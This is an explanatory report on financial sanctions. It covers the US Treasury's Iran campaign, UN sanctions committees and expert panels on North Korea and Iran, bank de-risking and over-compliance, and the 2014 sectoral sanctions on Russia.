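On 2 December the Treasury declared the campaign a success. Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026) summarises the Treasury's claims that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August, that its currency had fallen to about 3 million rials to the dollar, and that it had lost access to the networks that moved its money.

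The oil claim is weak evidence that financial sanctions work. *Bessent unveils sanctions designed to cripple Iran* (Ravid, 2026) reports that the naval blockade was already stopping most of Iran's exports when Bessent announced the campaign. A warning to banks is also unlikely to empty every loading terminal within a day.

The Treasury said the rial had fallen by more than 60 percent in less than a year, which implies that a dollar had cost about 1.2 million rials at the start. A dollar already cost 2 million rials on 24 August, so about two-thirds of the rial's loss in dollar value came before the campaign began. The campaign may have contributed to the rest, but so did the war, the blockade and the earlier sanctions.

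The changes in foreign banking are better evidence, because the blockade could not have closed bank branches. Turkey took control of Golden Global after the US listing and revoked Bank Mellat's licence in September. Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's licence in October, the Emirates restricted Bank Melli's branches, and Bank Sepah's British subsidiary collapsed in November. The Treasury is again describing its own success, and governments in a region at war may have had their own reasons to act. But several of these steps closely match what Bessent had asked for.

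The earlier campaign was incomplete. Saderat and Sepah, the first two banks the Treasury singled out, in 2006 and 2007, still had operations in Beirut and London nearly 20 years later.

The Treasury kept widening the campaign in November. FinCEN acted to cut the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC Global off from the US financial system, accusing it of facilitating at least $16 billion in illicit finance (U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global’s Access to the U.S. Financial System*). On 23 November, OFAC issued more than two dozen shadow-banking listings, including Farzad Fashki's. Iran evidently still had channels worth attacking, although the Treasury said it had severed the networks.

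Iranian leaders have admitted the economic danger. Shortly before the campaign began, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and Iran's chief negotiator, said that military power would not save a country whose people were hungry. Iran's foreign ministry calls the American measures a "crime against humanity" and says that international law obliges other countries not to apply them. Ravid points out that years of sanctions had not significantly changed Iran's regional behaviour or its nuclear stance. When the Treasury marked the campaign's first 100 days, Bessent was still demanding that Iran accept that it would never have a nuclear weapon, and officials were preparing more sanctions.

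## UN sanctions committees and panels of experts

Iran can argue that other countries have no duty to apply American sanctions, but UN members must apply the Security Council's sanctions because they agree in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. However, the Council has no equivalent of the US Treasury. It relies on committees of diplomats and small teams of investigators, and on national governments for enforcement.

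### From a resolution to a frozen account

The Council must first determine that there is a threat to international peace. Article 41 of the Charter then allows it to order measures short of force, including "complete or partial interruption of economic relations". A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

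The Security Council normally sets up a committee of all fifteen members for each sanctions programme. The committee decides by consensus, so even the ten non-permanent members, who have no veto in the Council itself, can block a decision.

If the United States wants a committee to list the Dubai trading company that paid for a terrorist group's weapons, it submits the company's details and a statement of the case against it. UN staff circulate the proposal under a "no-objection procedure", so it passes unless a member objects within a set number of working days. A member can also put it on hold while asking for more information. OFAC often needs other agencies to agree to a listing too, but they all answer to the same President, whereas the governments on a UN committee may be on opposite sides of the conflict that led to the sanctions.

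If nobody objects, UN staff add the company to the committee's list and notify governments. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026), a post on a compliance blog, reprints one of these notices. The North Korea committee changed an entry on Friday 13 November 2026, and the e-mail notice went out the following Monday. Governments also receive a formal diplomatic note.

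After the UN lists a company, each government has to apply the listing under its own law before banks there must freeze the company's accounts. The United States does this through the UN Participation Act and OFAC's list, while the European Union passes a regulation that binds banks in every member state. Some countries' laws adopt the UN list automatically, but others need a new order for each name. The Financial Action Task Force expects governments to freeze assets within hours of a UN listing. Governments must also punish banks that ignore the freeze, because the UN cannot fine a bank or threaten to close its dollar accounts. They must also forward requests to release money for food or legal fees to the UN sanctions committee.

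### How a panel of experts works

For most of the 1990s nobody at the UN systematically checked whether governments were applying its sanctions. This began to change with Angola, where the Council had banned sales of arms and fuel to the rebel movement UNITA in 1993 and purchases of its diamonds in 1998. Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Angola committee, persuaded the Council to appoint a panel of experts to investigate how UNITA was still getting weapons. In March 2000 the panel accused the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping UNITA to trade diamonds for arms. Both governments denied it. The panel could only embarrass them, but UN reports had rarely named serving heads of state, and the Council later appointed panels for most of its sanctions programmes.

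A panel usually has four to eight members, such as specialists in weapons, finance, customs or shipping. The Secretary-General proposes the members, and the committee has to approve them. A panel costs at most a few million dollars a year, and the Council generally has to renew the panel's mandate every year or so.

The experts write to governments and companies, inspect seized cargo, and compare shipping records with satellite photographs. They are expected to use more than one source and to let the accused reply before they report. They can visit a country only with its permission and cannot demand bank records or search a warehouse, and governments often leave their letters unanswered. Unlike FinCEN, which US firms must report to, a UN panel must rely mostly on what governments choose to share and what it can find in public sources. It can recommend names for the sanctions list, but the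 committee decides whether to add them.

### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

The committee on al-Qaeda and the Taliban raised a different problem, because it gave the people it listed no hearing and, at first, no reasons. The Council created the committee in October 1999, when it ordered governments to freeze Taliban funds. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and his associates. After the attacks of September 2001 the United States proposed many more names, and the committee accepted most of them quickly.

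A UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, in October 2001, and the European Union then froze his assets. Kadi sued in the EU courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze because he had not been told the evidence against him and could not effectively challenge it. The court said it was judging only the EU regulation, not the UN resolution behind it. After the ruling, the UN Charter still required European governments to freeze money that EU law might order them to release.

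The court had left the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct the procedure. They sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and renewed the freeze. The EU's lower court annulled it again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in July 2013. It held that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one of the reasons. This is a more demanding review than OFAC faces in American courts.

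The Council responded to this and other criticism by creating the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. The Ombudsperson is an independent official who collects information from governments, questions the listed person and recommends whether to remove the name. At first the committee could ignore the recommendation. Since June 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. A single government can no longer keep a person on the list just by withholding consent in the committee.

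Kadi petitioned the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him from its list in October 2012, before the final European judgment. OFAC kept him on its own list until November 2014. Most of the petitions that the Ombudsperson's office has completed have ended in removal. This suggests that many listings were weak or out of date, although people with good cases are probably more likely to apply.

Governments can still refuse to show the Ombudsperson secret evidence. The office also covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. People on the UN's other lists, including those for North Korea and Iran, have to apply for removal through a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat, which does not give them the same independent recommendation.

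### What the North Korea panel found

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and had passed ten resolutions by the end of 2017, according to a list in a monitoring report published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and Russia voted for all of them. In 2009 the Council added a panel of experts, which had seven members at first and later eight.

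One of the panel's best-known cases began in July 2013, when Panama stopped a North Korean ship on its way from Cuba and found two fighter aircraft and other weapons under sacks of sugar. The panel identified the ship's operator as Ocean Maritime Management, which the committee listed a year later. The company then renamed and re-registered many of its ships, so the panel had to trace them again, just as OFAC had to keep following the Cali cartel's companies.

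Other reports described a Malaysian front company that sold military radios, and tankers that transferred oil to North Korean ships at sea. In its last report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023 that had earned North Korea about $3 billion.

The reports also embarrassed members of the committee that received them. China held up the panel's first annual report for months in 2010 and blocked publication of the next one in 2011, although it leaked. In 2018 Russia objected to passages about its dealings with North Korea, and the panel changed its report. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of editing an independent document, and the United States objected to releasing the altered version. Panels rely mainly on publicity, so they are badly weakened if the governments they criticise can delay or edit what they publish.

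### The veto of March 2024

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted for it, and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April.

Russia had an obvious motive, since it was fighting in Ukraine with North Korean ammunition and missiles, which UN sanctions forbid it to buy. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, a blog post highly critical of both governments, writes that the panel's last report confirmed several Russian violations. Shortly before the mandate ended, UN monitors also reported that debris from a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon.

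Russia said the Council should review the sanctions themselves every year. This argument has some merit, because the North Korea sanctions have no end date and the United States can keep them in place indefinitely by vetoing any change. Russia had resented the Iraq embargo for the same reason. But Russia's veto did not loosen the sanctions, because only the panel needed a yearly vote. Inspectors under an AI agreement would be just as vulnerable to a veto if they needed regular approval from every powerful state they inspected.

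The North Korea committee still exists but has done little. It had no chair in August 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council. Greece chaired it in 2025 but was appointed only in May. The committee can still agree on minor business, such as the change to the list in November 2026.

North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports have recovered since the panel closed, according to a human rights group in Seoul cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The group says the trade runs through China and Russia. The loss of the panel may have made the trade easier, but the panel had reported illegal coal shipments for years without stopping them. Russia's and China's growing tolerance of the trade probably matters more.

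### The eleven-state monitoring team

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Russia and China are not members of the team, so they cannot veto its reports. The team had published three reports by September 2026.

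| Date | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Military cooperation with Russia | North Korea sent arms and troops, and Russia sent back fuel and weapons |
| October 2025 | Hacking and IT workers | North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in nine months |
| September 2026 | Workers abroad | North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025 |

The first report confirmed in detail what Ukraine and its allies had been saying, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second attributed the theft of $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit to North Korea, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. That theft made up about 85 percent of the total. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North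 Korea specialists 38 North, calls the second report one of the most comprehensive accounts of the country's cyber operations. The team drew on intelligence from private companies as well as information from governments.

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers violations of the UN requirement that governments send home all North Koreans earning money in their countries by the end of 2019. MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries. China has the most, with 20,000 to 70,000, and about 10,000 new workers arrived there between January 2025 and January 2026. Russia has 15,000 to 30,000, and MSMT says Russia disguises some as students and employs others in drone factories. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of the workers' wages.

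These ranges are wide and hard to reconcile. The two lowest estimates, $450 million and 35,600 workers, would mean about $12,600 a year for each worker. But MSMT puts average wages in Russia at $7,500, and says wages there can be up to five times those in China. IT workers, some of whom earn $10,000 a month, may explain part of the difference. The report is better evidence that the programme is large and continuing than of how much money it raises.

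MSMT told 35 countries in advance what it planned to publish about workers on their territory and printed replies that contained substantial new information. UN panels similarly let the accused respond. However, MSMT's information comes from its own member governments and public sources, and all eleven members are US allies or partners. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so its findings were harder to dismiss as Western. The panel also reported twice a year on sanctions as a whole, while MSMT has produced three reports in nearly two years, each on a single topic.

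North Korea calls the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea can be expected to object as the target of sanctions, but some Council members also doubt the team's authority, according to Security Council Report, which suggests that the team admit more countries and explain more about how it works.

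MSMT has no committee to receive its recommendations, so governments have to make any new listings themselves. In October 2026 its members and the EU issued a joint statement that cited MSMT's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and workers abroad (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). Those sanctions do not bind China or Russia, where most of the workers are.

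### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran expected that Russia or China might one day veto new sanctions, so they reversed the usual effect of a veto. Under resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, any party could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions suspended, or they would return automatically. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, and no other country could then stop the sanctions from returning.

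France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the relief failed without a veto, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. A week later China and Russia tried to delay the sanctions and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, among other measures.

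Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran were not validly restored. Russia argued that the Europeans had to complete the nuclear agreement's dispute-settlement procedure before going to the Security Council (Security Council Report (2025)). Both governments also say that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's involvement with Iran's nuclear programme. The Europeans reply that the old sanctions were already back in force by then, so only the parts of the resolution that suspended them expired.

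The sanctions returned three weeks before the expiry date, so the argument about expiry depends on whether the procedure for restoring them was valid. The Europeans have the better case on procedure. Resolution 2231 required only that a party believe there had been a serious violation, although the nuclear agreement also called for that party to describe its efforts to settle the dispute first. The Europeans were also still parties to the agreement, unlike the United States when it tried the same procedure in 2020, two years after leaving. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members rejected that attempt. But no court has ruled on the question, and each government is acting on its own view of the law.

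The snapback procedure restored the sanctions on Iran and the committee that oversees them, which dates from 2006, but the committee held no meetings in the next nine months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Russia and China blocked an American proposal to update the sanctions list, the appointment of eight experts whom UN officials had proposed, and the committee's reports to the Council. They allowed 13 requests to release frozen money, but wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. Because the committee decides by consensus, they could block any step that might increase the pressure on Iran while still allowing steps that eased it.

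Security Council members could not agree on who should chair the Iran committee, so they could not settle the chairs of the other committees, including the one on North Korea. By August 2026 the deadlock had lasted eight months, a record according to Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. The United States also accused Russia and China of delaying or refusing experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic.

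The Iran panel ended without starting work. Its mandate had returned with the sanctions but needed renewing by 26 September 2026. On 17 September, eleven Security Council members voted to renew it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The US deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, while Russia's ambassador said the resolution had no legal basis (Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)).

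The committee has no fixed term, so it did not expire with the panel (The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would work on finding the committee a chair and updating its list (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*), but Russia and China can block both steps.

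By 1 October the United States was seeking a separate multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). It may find more members for this body than the North Korea team has. In January 2026, 40 countries joined the United States in Prague to discuss how to apply the restored sanctions, and several were due to receive American technical help (Iran Watch, *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions*, 2026). But China, where Iran has earned most of its oil revenue, does not accept that any UN sanctions on Iran remain in force.

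## Why banks cut off more customers than sanctions require

Sanctions also stop many payments that no government has banned. A bank may refuse to send a charity's money to Yemen even though the charity, the recipient and the purpose are legal. Most large European banks similarly stayed out of Iran after 2016. Specialists call it over-compliance when a firm refuses business that sanctions allow because it fears penalties or extra costs. Suppliers, donors and governments do it too, according to a United Nations report on humanitarian aid. De-risking is when a bank drops a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging each case, and its reasons may be unrelated to sanctions.

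### The bank's calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank earns $10,000 a year from a small charity that pays for clinics in Yemen. Checking who runs and supplies the clinics costs the bank $8,000 a year, which leaves a profit of $2,000. Despite these checks, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that some of the money reaches a listed group and the bank has to pay a $500 million penalty. That risk costs the bank an average of $5,000 a year, so it can expect to lose $3,000 a year by keeping the charity as a customer.

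The charity is worth keeping as a customer only if the bank's chance of a penalty is below 1 in 250,000. Such penalties are too rare for anyone to know whether the true chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, so a cautious bank will probably assume the worse figure. More thorough checks might lower the risk, but another $2,000 spent on them would erase the profit. The bank could also charge the charity more, but the money would come out of the clinics' budget.

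If the bank has 200 such customers, it spends $1.6 million a year on checks to earn $400,000, and faces an average of $1 million a year in OFAC penalties for serving the wrong people. It does better to close all 200 accounts, even if every charity is honest. It also loses little by turning away lawful customers, because OFAC does not penalise banks for refusing them. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) attributes banks' fear of large penalties to cases like that of BNP Paribas, which had set aside only $1.1 billion for a US fine of almost $9 billion.

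### Lost correspondent accounts

The best data on de-risking concern banks that stop serving other banks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) used SWIFT messages to count the foreign banks that each country's banks exchange payments with. The total fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. By 2022 the total had fallen by about a quarter, and it has declined more slowly since, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026).

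The number of correspondent banking relationships fell more in some regions and currencies than in others. The Financial Stability Board (2018), an international body that monitors the financial system, found that it fell by 9 percent in Northern America between 2011 and 2017 but by 28 percent in the rest of the Americas. Worldwide, it fell by 23 percent for dollar payments and 15.5 percent for all currencies (ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018)). The World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation surveyed 300 banks in 92 countries, and 27 percent reported having fewer correspondent relationships. In sub-Saharan Africa the figure was 35 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Correspondent Banking Declines Amid Regulatory Pressures, Says IMF*.

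Few countries lost access altogether. Rice and von Peter estimated that in 2018 banks could send money directly between at least 14 percent of all pairs of countries and territories, and through a single intermediary country between another 74 percent. Eight destinations could not receive payments even through two intermediaries, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. Most countries face longer and often more expensive payment routes. But the Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* warns that the losses put the whole Pacific financial system at risk.

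### Sanctions, money-laundering rules and low profits

In a Financial Stability Board survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because their business strategy had changed. About a third said that some accounts were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22 percent mentioned compliance and reputation.

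Borchert and colleagues surveyed the banks on the other side, and 91 of them in 28 economies completed the survey. Thirty-seven percent said the main reason for the decline was that they brought in too little business to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32 percent said it was that foreign banks had left because of stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules. Only 3 percent blamed weaker demand from their own customers. Low profits and regulation are linked causes, because an account that earned a small profit when checks were cheap may lose money when they become expensive.

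Rice and von Peter also found that countries the Financial Action Task Force had repeatedly named as high-risk for money laundering lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. The number of years a country had spent under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, and some countries under long-standing sanctions, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents. The effect of sanctions is hard to isolate in Syria, Yemen and North Korea, which also had shrinking economies and were on the Task Force's list.

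This suggests that money-laundering controls and weak economies explain more of the pattern than country sanctions do. But comparing countries can miss the effect of sanctions penalties, which can scare a bank away from places that are not under sanctions. BNP Paribas's fine concerned only a few sanctioned countries, but Borchert and colleagues argue that it led banks to reconsider correspondent business worldwide.

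### German banks in sanctioned countries

*Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) gives clearer evidence that sanctions themselves reduce lending. It examines eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015, using monthly reports that German banks must file with the central bank. After governments imposed sanctions, banks in Germany cut their loans and other assets in the sanctioned country by 38 percent relative to their assets elsewhere. The abstract of the 2023 journal version puts the fall at about 37 percent.

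The reports give totals for each country without naming borrowers, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the law required. Such sanctions usually have few targets, so a fall of more than a third suggests some over-compliance. But those targets may include a country's largest banks and companies, in which case the law could have required much of the fall.

The German banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries did not, on average, reduce their business in sanctioned countries. Those in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force increased it by 66 percent, although they accounted for only 2.6 percent of all the foreign affiliates' business there. Efing and colleagues suggest that banks may have moved legal business to places with less paperwork. In the journal version, Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) found that lending also rose at affiliates in countries that had adopted the same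 sanctions but had weak institutions and anticrime policies. It therefore seems to matter how strictly a country enforces sanctions, as well as whether it has adopted them.

### Somali remittances and aid to Syria

Somalis abroad send home money worth more than a quarter of Somalia's GDP. Because US sanctions on Somalia cover only listed parties, a worker in Minneapolis may legally send $200 to a parent in Mogadishu. But the remittance company combines many such transfers into one payment, and its bank cannot see who finally receives the money. Some of it might reach al-Shabaab, the listed armed group that controls much of the south.

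In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many remittance companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest in Somalia. Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, stopped doing so in February 2015. Its regulator had ordered it in 2014 to improve its money-laundering controls. Sanctions made a mistake more dangerous for the bank, but the immediate pressure came from the money-laundering rules. Transfers continued because some companies began to move cash by courier, often through Dubai.

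Sanctions played a larger part in Syria, where the United States restricted most trade and finance until 2025 and where groups on sanctions lists held territory in which aid organisations worked. OFAC had licensed a wide range of relief work, but banks still delayed or refused aid organisations' transfers, sometimes to offices in Turkey or Lebanon. The organisations often turned to cash or informal money changers. Most aid organisations kept their bank accounts, so figures on account closures miss much of the problem. A delay of several weeks can leave a clinic unable to buy fuel or pay staff, even if the bank eventually sends the money.

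### Wider enforcement and its costs

Over-compliance helps the Treasury because banks refuse many customers whom OFAC has never investigated. A front company can lose its account because its trade looks odd or its owner is hard to identify, without OFAC having to write an evidentiary memorandum or defend a listing in court. The government pays nothing for this enforcement. A body enforcing an AI agreement could benefit in the same way, but banks might also drop honest computer dealers in any country the body suspected of buying forbidden chips.

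When banks refuse customers, they harm those customers and others who depend on them. Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, comparing firms in towns where at least one bank had lost a correspondent bank with similar firms in towns where none had. The affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35 points less likely four years later. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up the difference, and after four years their workforces were 12 percent smaller than at the comparison firms.

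These effects are surprisingly large. Their exact sizes are uncertain because one of the two statistical methods showed small differences between the groups before the banks lost their correspondents. But the results were similar when the researchers matched each firm to its own main bank, which makes it more likely that the lost relationships caused harm.

De-risking can also hide payments from the government. The Treasury warned in *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023) that de-risking pushes financial activity out of the regulated system. A courier carrying cash to Dubai does not create a SWIFT message for an analyst to search. Rice and von Peter found that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite losing correspondent banks, and suggested that some of the money may have moved through less regulated channels. This evidence is indirect,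 since the remaining banks could also have carried more remittances.

### Licences and comfort letters

OFAC's usual remedy is a general licence. After the February 2023 earthquake, it issued one for relief to Syria that lasted about six months, partly to reassure banks, although existing licences already allowed much of this work. But a licence permits payments without requiring banks to process them, so a bank can still decide that a customer is not worth the trouble.

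A comfort letter assures a particular bank that the government will not penalise it for a described transaction. The United States offered such written assurances to banks in the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, a channel opened in 2020 for sales of food and medicine to Iran. Banks and exporters had to supply detailed information in return, and little trade followed. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* calls the scheme "ill-fated" and argues that the government needs to share more of the risk with banks.

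The government has occasionally taken on the risk itself. In 2007 the United States agreed to let North Korea recover about $25 million from Banco Delta Asia, but private banks would not handle the money, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York eventually sent it through Russia's central bank. The payment was politically important enough to justify this arrangement, which would be impractical for thousands of ordinary payments.

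### The UN humanitarian exemption

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by fourteen votes to none, with one abstention, according to the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024). The resolution created a standing exemption from UN asset freezes. Aid organisations it covers, and the banks and suppliers that serve them, may provide money and goods needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs without first asking a sanctions committee for permission.

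Governments still had to put the exemption into their own law, and Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) urged them not to narrow it. OFAC added similar general licences to many of its programmes the same month. The EU applied the exemption to its sanctions on Somalia, Yemen and several other countries in February 2023, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption*.

Aid groups reported some improvements in the first year (The Global Observatory, *One Year On*, 2023). Snyder (2025) interviewed UN officials and aid workers for *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664* and also found better access, but private companies were still holding back and overlapping sanctions still caused confusion. The earlier example helps to explain why companies held back. Even if the exemption removed all risk of a penalty, the bank would earn only $2,000 a year from the charity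 and would still have to check that the charity was genuine.

### The Treasury's 2023 strategy

In April 2023 the Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking, which Congress had ordered it to study. The Treasury named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023)) and the cost of money-laundering compliance as a key one (ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023)). Small and medium-sized money service businesses, such as remittance companies, were among the customers banks dropped most often, according to Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023).

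Commentators disagreed about how far the Treasury had accepted responsibility. Just Security saw a clear shift, because the department had previously blamed market forces largely unrelated to government policy. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, thought the department still played down the government's role and offered nothing new. The Treasury did acknowledge that its rules affect banks' profits. On those rules, however, it recommended only that the government consider clarifying and revising them. Such changes might make checks cheaper, but banks would still risk a large penalty.

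### Account closures in the United States

The second Trump administration took up a different complaint, that banks were closing Americans' accounts for political or religious reasons. President Trump signed Executive Order 14331 on "fair banking" in August 2025. In April 2026 two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), adopted a rule to carry out part of it. The rule bars both agencies from criticising a bank for the harm a customer might do to its reputation, or encouraging it to close an account for that reason. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026)).

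The rule (Federal Register, 2026) will probably do little for remittance companies and aid groups, because it restricts regulators and leaves banks free to choose their customers. It also leaves sanctions duties unchanged, although it bars examiners from using money-laundering concerns as a pretext for acting on reputation. Some commenters on the draft wanted banks to explain closures to customers, but the two agencies replied that this was outside the rule's scope. Banks may give reasons as long as they do not reveal a suspicious activity report, and Pratt (2026) argues for making such explanations mandatory in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*.

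In October 2026 the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. Some policies restricted whole industries, such as coal and firearms. The head of the OCC called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026)). The policies alone do not show how many customers the banks turned away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then took action against the banks (Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026)).

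Other government policies may instead be pushing banks to close accounts. More than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost their accounts in the months before June 2026, and experts cited by Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, believe the banks were responding to the administration's restrictions on immigrants.

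## Sectoral sanctions on Russia in 2014 and the full blocking of 2022

When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Treasury had spent eight years persuading foreign banks to leave Iran, but it could not simply repeat that campaign. Russia was the world's largest exporter of natural gas and one of the two largest exporters of crude oil. Korhonen (2019), in *Economic Sanctions on Russia and Their Effects*, writes that governments had perhaps never sanctioned such a large and well-integrated economy. European countries bought much of the oil and gas and paid for it through Russian banks. Cutting off those banks would have hurt the allies whose cooperation the United States needed.

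Russia was more vulnerable as a borrower than as a gas exporter. In 2013 its foreign debt equalled 32 percent of GDP, and banks and companies owed 90 percent of it (Mamonov and Pestova, *The Price of War*, 2023). Europe could not quickly replace Russian gas, but Western investors could easily do without Russian bonds. In 2014 the United States and its allies therefore restricted Russia's borrowing and let most trade and payments continue.

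### Executive Order 13662 and its directives

President Obama signed Executive Order 13662, the basis for the sectoral sanctions on Russia, on 20 March 2014. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew chose financial services and energy as the first sectors on 16 July, and OFAC issued the first two directives, each with its own list of firms. OFAC's *Directive 1 Pursuant to EO 13662* barred Americans from dealing in the listed banks' new shares or their new debt lasting more than 90 days. It allowed all other transactions, so a listed bank could still keep dollar accounts and send payments through New York.

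The first list of banks included only Gazprombank and the state development bank VEB. The next day a Russian missile brought down a Malaysia Airlines passenger jet over eastern Ukraine, and the EU soon adopted similar limits. On 12 September the United States added Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and cut the limit to 30 days. The EU made the same cut, according to International Trade Insights' *US and EU Tighten Sanctions Against Russian Banks Defense and Energy Sectors* (2014). Congress tightened the American limits again in a 2017 sanctions act. The table combines the dates and names in Akin Gump's *Implementing CAATSA* with the two directives of September 2014.

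| Directive | Firms covered | Longest new debt allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sberbank, VTB, Gazprombank, VEB, Russian Agricultural Bank, Bank of Moscow | 90 days from July 2014, 30 days from September 2014, 14 days from November 2017 | No new shares |
| 2 | Rosneft, Novatek, Gazprom Neft, Transneft | 90 days from July 2014, 60 days from November 2017 | None |
| 3 | Defence firms | 30 days from September 2014 | None |
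| 4 | Oil and gas companies | No limit | No goods, services or technology for deepwater, Arctic offshore or shale oil projects |

Treasury was similarly cautious about energy in Directive 4. The deepwater and Arctic fields it covered would take years to produce oil, so the ban threatened Russia's future output without removing any oil from the market in 2014.

### Refinancing a bond

Suppose a Russian bank sold American investors a $1 billion bond in March 2012, due in March 2015, and OFAC listed the bank under Directive 1 in July 2014. The investors may keep or sell the bond because the bank issued it before the sanctions. The bank may also repay them through banks in New York.

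Normally the bank would raise the $1 billion by selling a new three-year bond. But by March 2015, Americans could not buy, trade or help arrange new debt of the bank that lasted longer than 30 days. The U.S. Treasury's *Questions Related to Sectoral Sanctions under Executive Order 13662* (2014) explains that the rule also covers debt issued "on behalf of, or for the benefit of" a listed bank, so having another company borrow for it would not help.

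The bank could try to fund itself with 30-day loans, but it would need about 37 consecutive loans to cover three years, or 78 under the later 14-day limit. A lender could refuse at any renewal, so the bank could not safely use the money for mortgages or factory loans. It would probably repay the bond from its own dollars, or from dollars supplied by Russia's central bank, and lend less at home.

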